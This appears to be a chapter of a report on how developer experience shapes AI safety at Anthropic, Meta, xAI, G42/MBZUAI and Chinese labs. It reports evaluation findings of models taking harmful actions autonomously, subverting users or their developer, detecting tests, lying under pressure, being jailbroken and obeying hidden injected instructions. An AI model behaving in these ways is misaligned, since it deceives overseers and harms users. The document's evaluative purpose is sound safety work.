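The grades mostly measure what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. One of the six graded areas rewards openness, and its indicators include answering the institute's survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas gives the same ranking, except that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai. But those areas also rely heavily on published documents, and Anthropic had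 serious incidents in 2026 despite earning the highest overall grade, a C+.

### Anthropic's head start

Few companies have started with as much relevant experience as Anthropic. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy. Other founders had helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, or had worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The founders had to leave OpenAI's models and code behind, but they kept their working relationships, as did the analysts who changed banks with their colleagues and performed no worse afterwards.

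Anthropic showed some of this competence early. It finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back until March 2023, partly to do more safety testing. In between, it published Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to criticise and correct its own answers using a written list of principles. Holding Claude back was a real decision to delay release, although waiting is easier for a company with no product on sale.

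Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, more than two years after the company was founded. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level would require. None of the older developers had published such a framework yet. OpenAI, which was then eight years old, published its first that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's delay therefore mostly reflects how long the whole field took to come up with safety frameworks, rather than how long the company needed to gain experience, and later entrants could copy the idea.

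A new developer can copy a safety framework more easily than the judgement needed to apply it. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it had to decide whether the model came close to automating AI research. According to the evidence in the index, the decision rested partly on the judgement of the company's responsible scaling officer, who had talked to employees and watched how their research was progressing. A new developer could adopt the same rule immediately, but its officer would have no earlier models to compare with.

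Other parts of Anthropic's experience had gone out of date. The latest models could solve nearly all the hacking exercises the company had been using as tests, so it had to look for new ones. A newcomer would be at less of a disadvantage in this area, because everyone needs new tests.

The most serious criticism of Anthropic is that it weakened its commitment to pause. It had committed to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but version 3.0 of its policy commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the index's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened similar commitments.

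The usual defence is that less careful developers will take the lead if the most careful one stops alone. That may be right, but a frontier developer nearly always has competitors, so a commitment with this condition may never take effect. Anthropic is technically as able to pause as before, but in 2026 it had far more customers and investors to disappoint than when it held back the first Claude, and experience does not reduce that pressure.

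The founders' experience probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's high score. Mistral's founders had also worked at leading laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta, but their company came last. Unlike Mistral's founders, Anthropic's had already done safety research and had left OpenAI partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered more.

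### Meta's new laboratory

Meta tried to buy experience by recruiting people individually. Its Llama 4 models received mixed reviews in April 2025. *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* describes how Meta responded that June by paying $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals.

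Unlike a start-up, Meta already had computing power, security staff and more than a decade of AI research when these recruits joined. For someone from OpenAI, this was closer to a move between equal firms. Analysts who made that kind of move in Groysberg and colleagues' study took two years to recover.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's team spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems and launched its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta announced a revised safety framework at the same time, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It had published the earlier framework before the new laboratory existed, so this part of the work did not have to start from scratch.

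Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to catastrophe. If tests suggest that a model would substantially contribute to such a scenario, Meta rates the model high risk. Meta must then add safeguards, check that they work and assess the remaining risk before releasing it.

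Meta's chief AI officer, Wang, and its director of alignment and risk make the main decisions, and the director reports to Wang. Wang leads the laboratory that builds the models and also approves their release. Uber's self-driving unit had a similar overlap before its fatal crash, although Meta at least has a director who specialises in risk. The index's reviewers objected that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases.

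### What Meta's tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes many unflattering results. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it added refusals and monitoring. The finished system refused at least 98 per cent of requests in two sets of dangerous chemical and biological questions, more than any of the three rival models in the comparison. Meta had also tried early versions on a small percentage of users before the full launch, with these safeguards switched on.

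Muse Spark did worse on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model takes harmful actions when it works on its own. It took such actions in 47.7 per cent of cases, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models never did. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took them slightly more often than Muse Spark, so an experienced developer can have the same problem.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 three months after the launch. The figures in the next table are percentages from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), and lower is better.

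| Behaviour tested | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions when working on its own | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Giving in to attempts to bypass its safeguards | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 51.0 |
| Obeying an attacker's instructions hidden in data | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

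Meta's new laboratory therefore caught up with most of its rivals on these tests within about three months. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, so the improvement did not come simply from making the model refuse more. Hiring experienced individuals can evidently produce a team that quickly finds and fixes measurable faults.

However, Meta knew which tests Muse Spark had failed and could work on those. Zoom also fixed known faults within weeks, but this did not prove that it could find new ones. Muse Spark 1.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, so Meta had to improve its safeguards while the danger was growing. It could no longer rule out that the model's cyber abilities would be high risk without safeguards.

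Muse Spark also tended to detect when it was being tested, at the highest rate Apollo Research had seen in any model. In Meta's own tests, its output raised the possibility of a test in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0 per cent of samples from internal ones. Meta found evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

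Meta could use PropensityBench straight away because outside researchers had already built it, as the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* explains. But a model can more easily recognise a test whose contents are public, which limits how much a newcomer gains by using other people's tests. A developer therefore also needs people who can write good private tests.

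Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the July index, but its grade improved only from D to D+. It would have placed fourth even with a D, which is worth 1.0, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that score. However, the index covered evidence only up to 3 June, so it missed the improvements in Muse Spark 1.1.

The index's reviewers praised Meta's analysis of threats and its rewards for outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. They criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Suppressing dissent can hinder learning, because employees who fear punishment are less likely to report the small failures an organisation could learn from.

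Meta has sometimes published its safety reports after releasing the models. The report on Muse Spark is dated almost three weeks after the launch. In October 2026, Meta introduced a more capable model in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reported that the new model's card covered the same three dangers, but that Meta said only that the full report, with additional safety evaluations, would come "soon". Outsiders therefore could not check the most detailed evidence when the public started using the model.

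### A safety team that lasted three months

Meta also tried to hire an intact team. In late June 2026 it hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety start-up that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Jeon (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. One founder, the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, became Meta's vice-president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

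Meta let the Virtue staff go about three months later. A spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Jeon adds that the spokesperson cited a clash of working styles and said Meta's safety work would continue. This is the company's own explanation, and a disagreement about priorities could also have looked like a clash of styles.

The episode is an exception to the good results of buying teams elsewhere. Unlike Keybase's engineers at Zoom, a safety team has to persuade other people to change what they are building, so its members need good relationships outside the team as well as within it. Meta also already had a safety team, which published the Muse Spark 1.1 report within about two weeks of Virtue's arrival. The newcomers therefore had to fit in with colleagues who had their own methods.

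### Start-ups too new for a grade

The index leaves out the newest companies founded by people from older laboratories. Inclusion depended mainly on how well a developer's released models ranked in April 2026, and these start-ups had few or no models to rank by then.

Thinking Machines has more to show than most of the recent start-ups. It released Inkling, with results from four outside testing organisations, 17 months after its public launch in February 2025. But by then it had lost at least two co-founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had joined Meta by August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). The remaining staff still trained and tested a large model, but a start-up whose main advantage is a group of people who know one another loses some of that advantage each time one of them leaves.

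When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. This plan removes the commercial pressure to release a model too early. It also leaves the company without users who could report unexpected failures, and without system cards that outsiders could use to judge its competence. In Pisano's terms, Safe Superintelligence is relying almost entirely on learning before doing, in a field whose theory is still young. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in 2025.

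Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had both worked at Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in 2024. In October 2025 the company announced $2 billion in new funding and a plan to release frontier models with open weights. A start-up that publishes weights cannot recall a faulty model, so it needs most of its safety competence before its first major release, when it has had the least time to develop it.

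Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees in early 2025, and Reflection had about 60 when it announced its funding that year. Z.ai, a larger Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre alone had ten or more technical staff. To match that, a start-up of 20 people would have to assign half of its employees to safety. It can also buy outside tests, as Thinking Machines did.

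### Competition for the same people

Experienced safety staff are scarce. MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found plenty of promising junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore look for recruits who can work with little guidance, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. That helps a start-up whose founders come from a leading laboratory, because they already know whom to ask for recommendations.

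Some of the necessary experience can be gained only at frontier developers, where safety engineers have to make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research concluded that nobody can study this work from outside, and that developers mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. A newcomer usually has to hire people with this experience from a rival.

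An invented example shows why money cannot quickly solve the shortage of senior safety researchers. Suppose each senior researcher can train two juniors at a time, and a junior needs three years to become senior. The number of senior researchers could then at most triple every three years, which is about 44 per cent growth a year. If every developer tried to double its senior safety staff within a year, some would fail, however much they offered to pay.

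Some recruits leave before they recover what they lost by moving. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch left in September 2026, less than a year after joining, and had delayed the departure until the Muse launch. Neither Tulloch nor Metz was mainly a safety researcher, but safety staff leave too. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research work. In the index published that month, OpenAI still named Heidecke as one of the two leaders of its technical safety research.

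A developer can gain more from hiring someone than that person's previous employer loses. A laboratory with dozens of experienced safety staff may lose little when one of them leaves for a start-up that has none. But if such recruits resemble the surgeons and analysts, some of their skill will not move with them, and the start-up will gain little from helping them adjust if they leave within a year.

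## xAI: fast growth and safety documents that followed

Elon Musk's xAI also started with an experienced team, whose founding members included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It soon had the money to build some of the world's largest data centres. xAI says it built the first, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024.

xAI says in a data disclosure attached to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it was founded in March 2023 and began training Grok 1 that August. Contrary Research dates the founding to July 2023. The table lists xAI's main releases since early 2025 alongside its safety documents.

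| Date | Models | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | Draft framework |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | None |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | First framework; card for Grok 4 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | Card for Grok 4.1 |
| December 2025 | – | Second framework |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, already on sale | Fuller card for Grok 4.20 |
| June 2026 | – | Third framework |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion parameters | Card six days after release |
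| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Card on the day of release |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7, with a new base model | New safeguards announced |

Musk merged xAI with the social network X in 2025, and the combined company later became part of the rocket maker SpaceX, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). xAI now also goes by SpaceXAI.

### A launch without a system card

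Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that Grok 4 came without a system card, by then standard in the industry. The day before the launch, Grok's account on X had praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and said a code update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

On this account, the language model was not at fault. But xAI had changed a product used by millions without adequately checking the effect. The IAEA found a similar weakness at Barakah, where control over design changes was loose. In its favour, xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok, so outsiders can inspect at least part of what it changes.

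xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. It covered misuse, tendencies such as deception, and dangerous skills. xAI published its first framework the same day. It had released a draft in February and promised a revision within three months, but the revision took six.

After that, xAI had a template, and it reused many of the same tests in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). By August 2026, after about a year, it had at least learned to publish a card on launch day. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the release on the date printed on the card.

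### Three versions of the framework

The first version was xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). xAI revised it in December 2025 under a new title, and again in the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use; loss of control | The same two | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
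| Scale of harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Published thresholds | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 | The same two | None, only a reference to "risk tiers" |
| Who decides | "Risk owners" handle risks; nobody named for release decisions | Risk owners also carry out audits | Nobody named |
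| If a model crosses a threshold | No fixed consequence; benefits may outweigh the risk | The same | xAI proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |

The number of risks grew from two to four, but only harmful manipulation is new. The old category of malicious use already included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

xAI broke one of its own limits almost immediately. About a week after publishing the first framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, well above the permitted 50. xAI argued in the card that this did not matter much, because the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and was meant for coding. That may be right. But a company that can set aside a limit with an argument written at the time of release does not really have a limit. The Future of Life Institute likewise found no procedure connecting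 a breached threshold to a decision about release, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The institute stopped collecting evidence four weeks before the June 2026 framework took effect. In that version, xAI makes firmer commitments, which cover developing a model as well as releasing it. The company promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and some evaluation before every public release. However, without published numbers, outsiders can no longer catch a breach like the one in August 2025. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous knowledge, but readers cannot check this.

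The December version looks hurried. xAI repeated its August assessment that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, although it had released new models since then. It also pasted in the old text carelessly, leaving a footnote and a page number in the middle of a sentence about biology protocols.

### The limit on dishonesty

The 2025 frameworks set only one numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. It used MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, the yes counts as a lie.

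Critics objected that this has little to do with catastrophe. MASK mostly measures whether a model will follow an instruction at the expense of the truth. The usual worry about loss of control is nearly the opposite, that a model will pursue its own aims against its instructions. A model could fail MASK and still be easy to shut down. A model with hidden aims could pass, and it might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. xAI acknowledged this last problem in the framework but set a limit that did not account for it.

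A limit of one half is also very lenient. A model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass even if it answered honestly in far fewer than 51 per cent, because MASK puts evasive answers and questions on which the model has no settled belief in a separate category. Grok 2, an older model, lied in 63 per cent of cases and was honest in only 14 per cent.

Honesty is still worth measuring, because developers increasingly rely on models to report truthfully on their own work. xAI also said in 2025 that it planned to add other thresholds, but the December version added none.

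xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came closer to answering the critics. It gave a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI thought better instruction-following might explain the fall, which illustrates the objection, since a model can get better at following instructions without becoming any safer. More usefully, xAI ran an automated audit that put the model in scenarios designed to draw out particular kinds of harmful behaviour. The figures below are the percentages of scenarios in which it appeared, with Grok 4.20 running as a single agent.

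| Behaviour in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subversive action against a user | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| Subversive action against xAI | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Cooperation with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| Mention of being tested | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Grok 4.20 was therefore less likely to turn against its users or xAI, but twice as likely as Grok 4 to help with misuse when its operator's instructions encouraged misuse. xAI attributed this increase to the same improvement in following instructions. It also acknowledged that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

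The June 2026 framework dropped the dishonesty limit without a published replacement. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls the model's MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The dishonesty rate was 0.67 per cent on a modified benchmark that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. This change corrects a real flaw, but it means the figure cannot be compared with the earlier 27 per cent.

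On the published evidence, xAI came closest to answering its critics in April 2026, but the later Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards do not report a sabotage audit like the one from that month. The company may still run such audits privately, since its framework mentions simulated deployments.

### Documents that the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the date on xAI's second framework. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

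Several of the December changes match the Act. xAI quoted the Act's definition of catastrophic risk and promised to look for dangers such as evasion of oversight before using a model widely inside the company. But the Act lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a lenient one can satisfy it. It does not require an outside audit or official approval before a release.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter in 2025, and credits that chapter for the four risk areas in its June 2026 framework. It released the framework about a month before EU regulators were due to gain enforcement powers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also updated their frameworks as the American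 and European deadlines approached.

The Code requires more than the Californian law. Signatories have to define measurable risk tiers, leave a margin of safety and report on their models to the EU's AI Office. They do not have to publish everything, so regulators may see figures for xAI's tiers that the public cannot. Signatories also have to provide adequate staff and resources, but the Code sets no minimum.

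xAI's framework is therefore largely an imported procedure. In ten months the company replaced its own weak limits with a structure that outside experts had drafted. Carrying it out is harder. For example, xAI lists "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, among the methods it may use. The cards for Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 report none.

### Sexualised images and a lawsuit

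Around the turn of 2026, many people used Grok to make people in photographs appear undressed. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a global uproar. In mid-January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A week later, the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) from the family-media charity Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing content moderation.

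xAI's frameworks did little to prevent this, because they concentrated on catastrophes. A developer could comply fully with a law about incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people and still release an image tool that harms people one at a time. The danger was not hard to foresee, however. xAI's own refusal tests for Grok 4 Fast already covered requests for child sexual abuse material.

In June 2026 the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX for wrongful dismissal. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim joined in 2024, rose to a leadership position within months and repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, disregarded those instructions. Ba allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, just before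 Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

These are one side's allegations, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. If they are true, the dismissal came weeks after xAI promised in its first framework to protect employees who reported that the company was not following it.

The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, partly because the company had not answered its survey. xAI staff did run the April audit and train Grok to refuse dangerous requests. But the company was also losing experienced people. When Ba left in February 2026, half of the twelve founders had gone.

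### Lack of time or other priorities

xAI's defenders could reasonably say that it was young. It published its first framework 29 months after its founding, at about the same age as Anthropic. But Anthropic had to work out what such a framework should contain, while xAI could read those of several competitors.

Some of xAI's faults do look like inexperience or haste. Grok 4.20 carried out 30 per cent of the openly malicious tasks in a test of AI agents, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4, even though nobody was trying to trick it. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected results on several tests, including those for hacking, self-harm and dishonesty. It was right to correct them, but a less hurried team might have found the errors before publication.

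Time was short partly because Musk set a fast pace. In June 2026 he announced plans to release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The company did not quite keep that pace, but it released three flagship models between early July and late September.

A lack of money did not hold back xAI's safety work either. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff preferred rival tools such as Claude for programming. By July, SpaceX had gone public and bought the coding start-up Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A safety team of ten or twenty people would have cost very little by comparison, although experienced recruits are scarce.

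Many of the omissions also required little skill to fix. xAI could have delayed Grok 4 until its model card was ready, or blocked the editing of photographs of real people before users abused it. It published the card and restricted the editing once it came under pressure. As with Zoom's false claims about encryption, the quick response suggests that the company could have acted earlier.

The company's own results support this. It reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8 per cent of harmful or borderline hacking requests, compared with 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison is weaker because HackerBench, the test used, is xAI's own. Deutscher reports that the company also claimed records for Grok 4.7 on two benchmarks, including HackerBench. Still, if the results are roughly right, xAI can build effective safeguards when it decides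 to.

xAI's documents also show its focus on capabilities. The stated "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card is to describe what the model can do. It presents the model's ability to speed up AI research as a benefit to customers, although the Future of Life Institute had criticised xAI for not testing this ability as a danger.

xAI's leaders may sincerely believe in a different approach to safety. In 2025 the company argued that releasing Grok on X exposes it to public scrutiny and helps staff find and fix problems quickly. This works better for offensive posts than for private requests for help with a weapon, and xAI itself acknowledged that private use limits what outsiders can report.

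Both explanations are probably partly true, but priorities seem to explain more. Lack of time could explain weak tests of AI agents, but it does not easily explain why xAI released a model above a published limit, or why the audit was missing in July, three months after xAI had shown that it could run one.

Internal records would settle much of this. They could show whether safety staff asked for more people or time, who refused, and whether a bad test result ever delayed a launch. Kim's lawsuit may make some of these records public. If Ba was the main obstacle, as Kim alleges, safety work should have improved after February 2026. The April card fits that account, but the narrower cards that followed do not. If xAI slowed its releases to several months apart and still published no sabotage audit, lack of time would no longer be a plausible excuse.

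## State-backed labs and Chinese developers

At xAI, the owner decided how fast to move, and safety work had to fit that schedule. A government could be a more patient owner, because it can pay for years of preparation without having anything to sell. The United Arab Emirates left a finished reactor at its Barakah nuclear plant idle for two years until the operators were ready. But a government may also want a national AI model quickly, for prestige or to spread its technology abroad.

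### Who counts as state-backed

A state-backed lab is an AI developer that a government or its investment funds founded, own or mainly fund. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) qualifies because the government of Abu Dhabi founded it. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that launched the first K2 Think model with MBZUAI, is harder to classify because it has private investors, including Microsoft, as well as sovereign ones.

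China's best-known developers are private companies that work under state rules, and some have taken state money. The hedge fund High-Flyer owns DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026). When DeepSeek first accepted outside investors in 2026, it raised around 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng (South China Morning Post). The Decoder reports that China's state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights, which gives the government some influence over the company but not control.

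Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Alibaba Cloud is part of the e-commerce group Alibaba.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees much more state involvement. In a report on the risks of Chinese models, it argues that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. The committee wants Americans to stop depending on these models, so it has a reason to emphasise the developers' links to the state. Even if it is right, a company with some state shareholders can still make its own decisions about safety.

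### G42's framework and the K2 Think models

G42 published a safety framework early, on 6 February 2025 (Aletihad, *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework*, 2025), six months before xAI's first finished version. The evaluation group METR (2025) knew of only twelve such policies that spring. METR and another non-profit, SaferAI, helped G42 work out the framework's contents.

In its summary, G42 names two dangers that would require stronger safeguards: automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It sets out four levels of safeguards for releasing a model and four levels of security against theft. A governance board oversees compliance, and G42 promises an annual transparency report. The company planned to set up the board and basic security in the first six months, then expand monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, in the next six.

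*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure what companies have promised, while the K2 Think models give some evidence of what happened in practice.

MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched the first K2 Think seven months after G42 published its framework. The 32-billion-parameter model was built on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and showed users its full reasoning. *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that within hours, Alex Polyakov of the security firm Adversa AI found that this reasoning revealed the model's safety rules and used it to bypass them. Polyakov told SecurityWeek that most mainstream chatbots do not reveal their safety logic this way. Someone who had worked on one of those chatbots might have spotted the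 problem before the launch.

This does not show that G42 broke its own rules. Under its timetable, the company was only starting to expand its red-teaming. The model was small and probably fell below the framework's danger thresholds, in which case basic safeguards were enough. Polyakov's attack was also a single demonstration, so it cannot show how often the model's safeguards would have failed.

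MBZUAI tested the next version more thoroughly. *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the university replaced the Alibaba base model with its own and ran a wide range of safety tests before release.

| Area tested | Safe responses (%) | University's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate, crime and medical harm | 98.2 | Low |
| Misinformation and deception | 98.0 | Low |
| Discrimination, bias and toxicity | 97.3 | Low |
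| Privacy, personal data and physical safety | 83.0 | Critical |

The model refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write code that exploits security flaws, which the university calls an improvement of more than 66 per cent. The previous version therefore refused about half of such requests if the improvement is relative, or fewer than a quarter if it is in percentage points. The researchers had found this weakness and reduced it within five months.

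IFM released the model despite the "Critical" rating. The announcement describes the results in that area as satisfactory with room for improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the rating. It also gives no score that would have stopped the release. IFM's model card, *K2 Think V2*, makes users solely responsible for what they do with the model. Publishing a bad result on the day of release is to the university's credit, and xAI took about a year to start publishing its cards that promptly. But rating a risk as critical without changing anything in response is only the first part of safety work.

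The consequences were probably small because K2 Think V2 was well behind the frontier. It scored 73 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent a few months later. Being behind gives a state-backed lab a chance to learn from its mistakes on models that can do limited damage, as long as it does so before reaching the frontier.

### Which conditions of the nuclear programme carry over

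The Emirates' Barakah nuclear plant had an experienced vendor, an independent regulator, outside peer review and an owner willing to wait. The country's AI programme has only parts of these.

At the Barakah nuclear plant, the Korean builder took a stake in the operating company, and the builder's subsidiary sent experienced staff. Microsoft has a stake in G42, but that does not necessarily mean it will send people to work on the safety of G42's models. METR and SaferAI could help write a safety framework, but neither has run a frontier model for the public.

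The university has also chosen to rely less on others. It calls K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign", meaning it controls the whole process from the training data onwards. The nuclear programme instead accepted decades of dependence on Korea in return for working alongside people who knew the reactor. Independence also helps safety, since researchers should understand a base model they trained themselves better than one they downloaded from Alibaba, but they have to discover more of its faults on their own.

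The closest thing to a regulator in G42's framework is the company's own governance board. The regulator of the Barakah nuclear plant used its power to keep a finished reactor from starting. The release of K2 Think, a model with a critical risk rating, suggests that nobody with comparable power was checking it.

Outside review is the condition that the AI programme comes closest to meeting. The university publishes its training data, its code and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can inspect far more than they can at most AI companies. However, nobody is obliged to inspect this material, and any findings come too late to affect the release. By contrast, WANO visited Barakah's operators many times before start-up. The one outside evaluation in the university's announcement, by Artificial Analysis, measured abilities and accuracy, and found that the model's hallucination rate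 had fallen from 89 to 52 per cent.

The Emirates' willingness to delay an AI release is still untested. The university finished the new base model for K2 Think in December 2025 and released the reasoning model built on it in January, but a long delay would have been hard to justify for a model this far from the frontier.

### American tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai

The most detailed independent evidence on Chinese models comes from CAISI, a US government body that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. It built agents on the models and planted malicious instructions to divert them from their tasks. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulated environment. When testers used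 a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI had a political reason to find faults. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But choosing unfavourable tests is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94 to 8. Published weights may not fully explain it either, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, also had them.

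By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found in May 2026 that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were private, which made those harder to prepare for. CAISI's evaluation covered capability and cost, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had improved its safeguards.

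Z.ai did better. CAISI tested its GLM-5.2 model in the summer of 2026 and got mixed results.

| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building working exploits | 10 long tasks with no openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | CAISI's private question set | Answered more than American models but fewer than other Chinese models |
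| Hijacking by known attacks | 31 public attacks hidden in emails, calendars and documents | Never hijacked |
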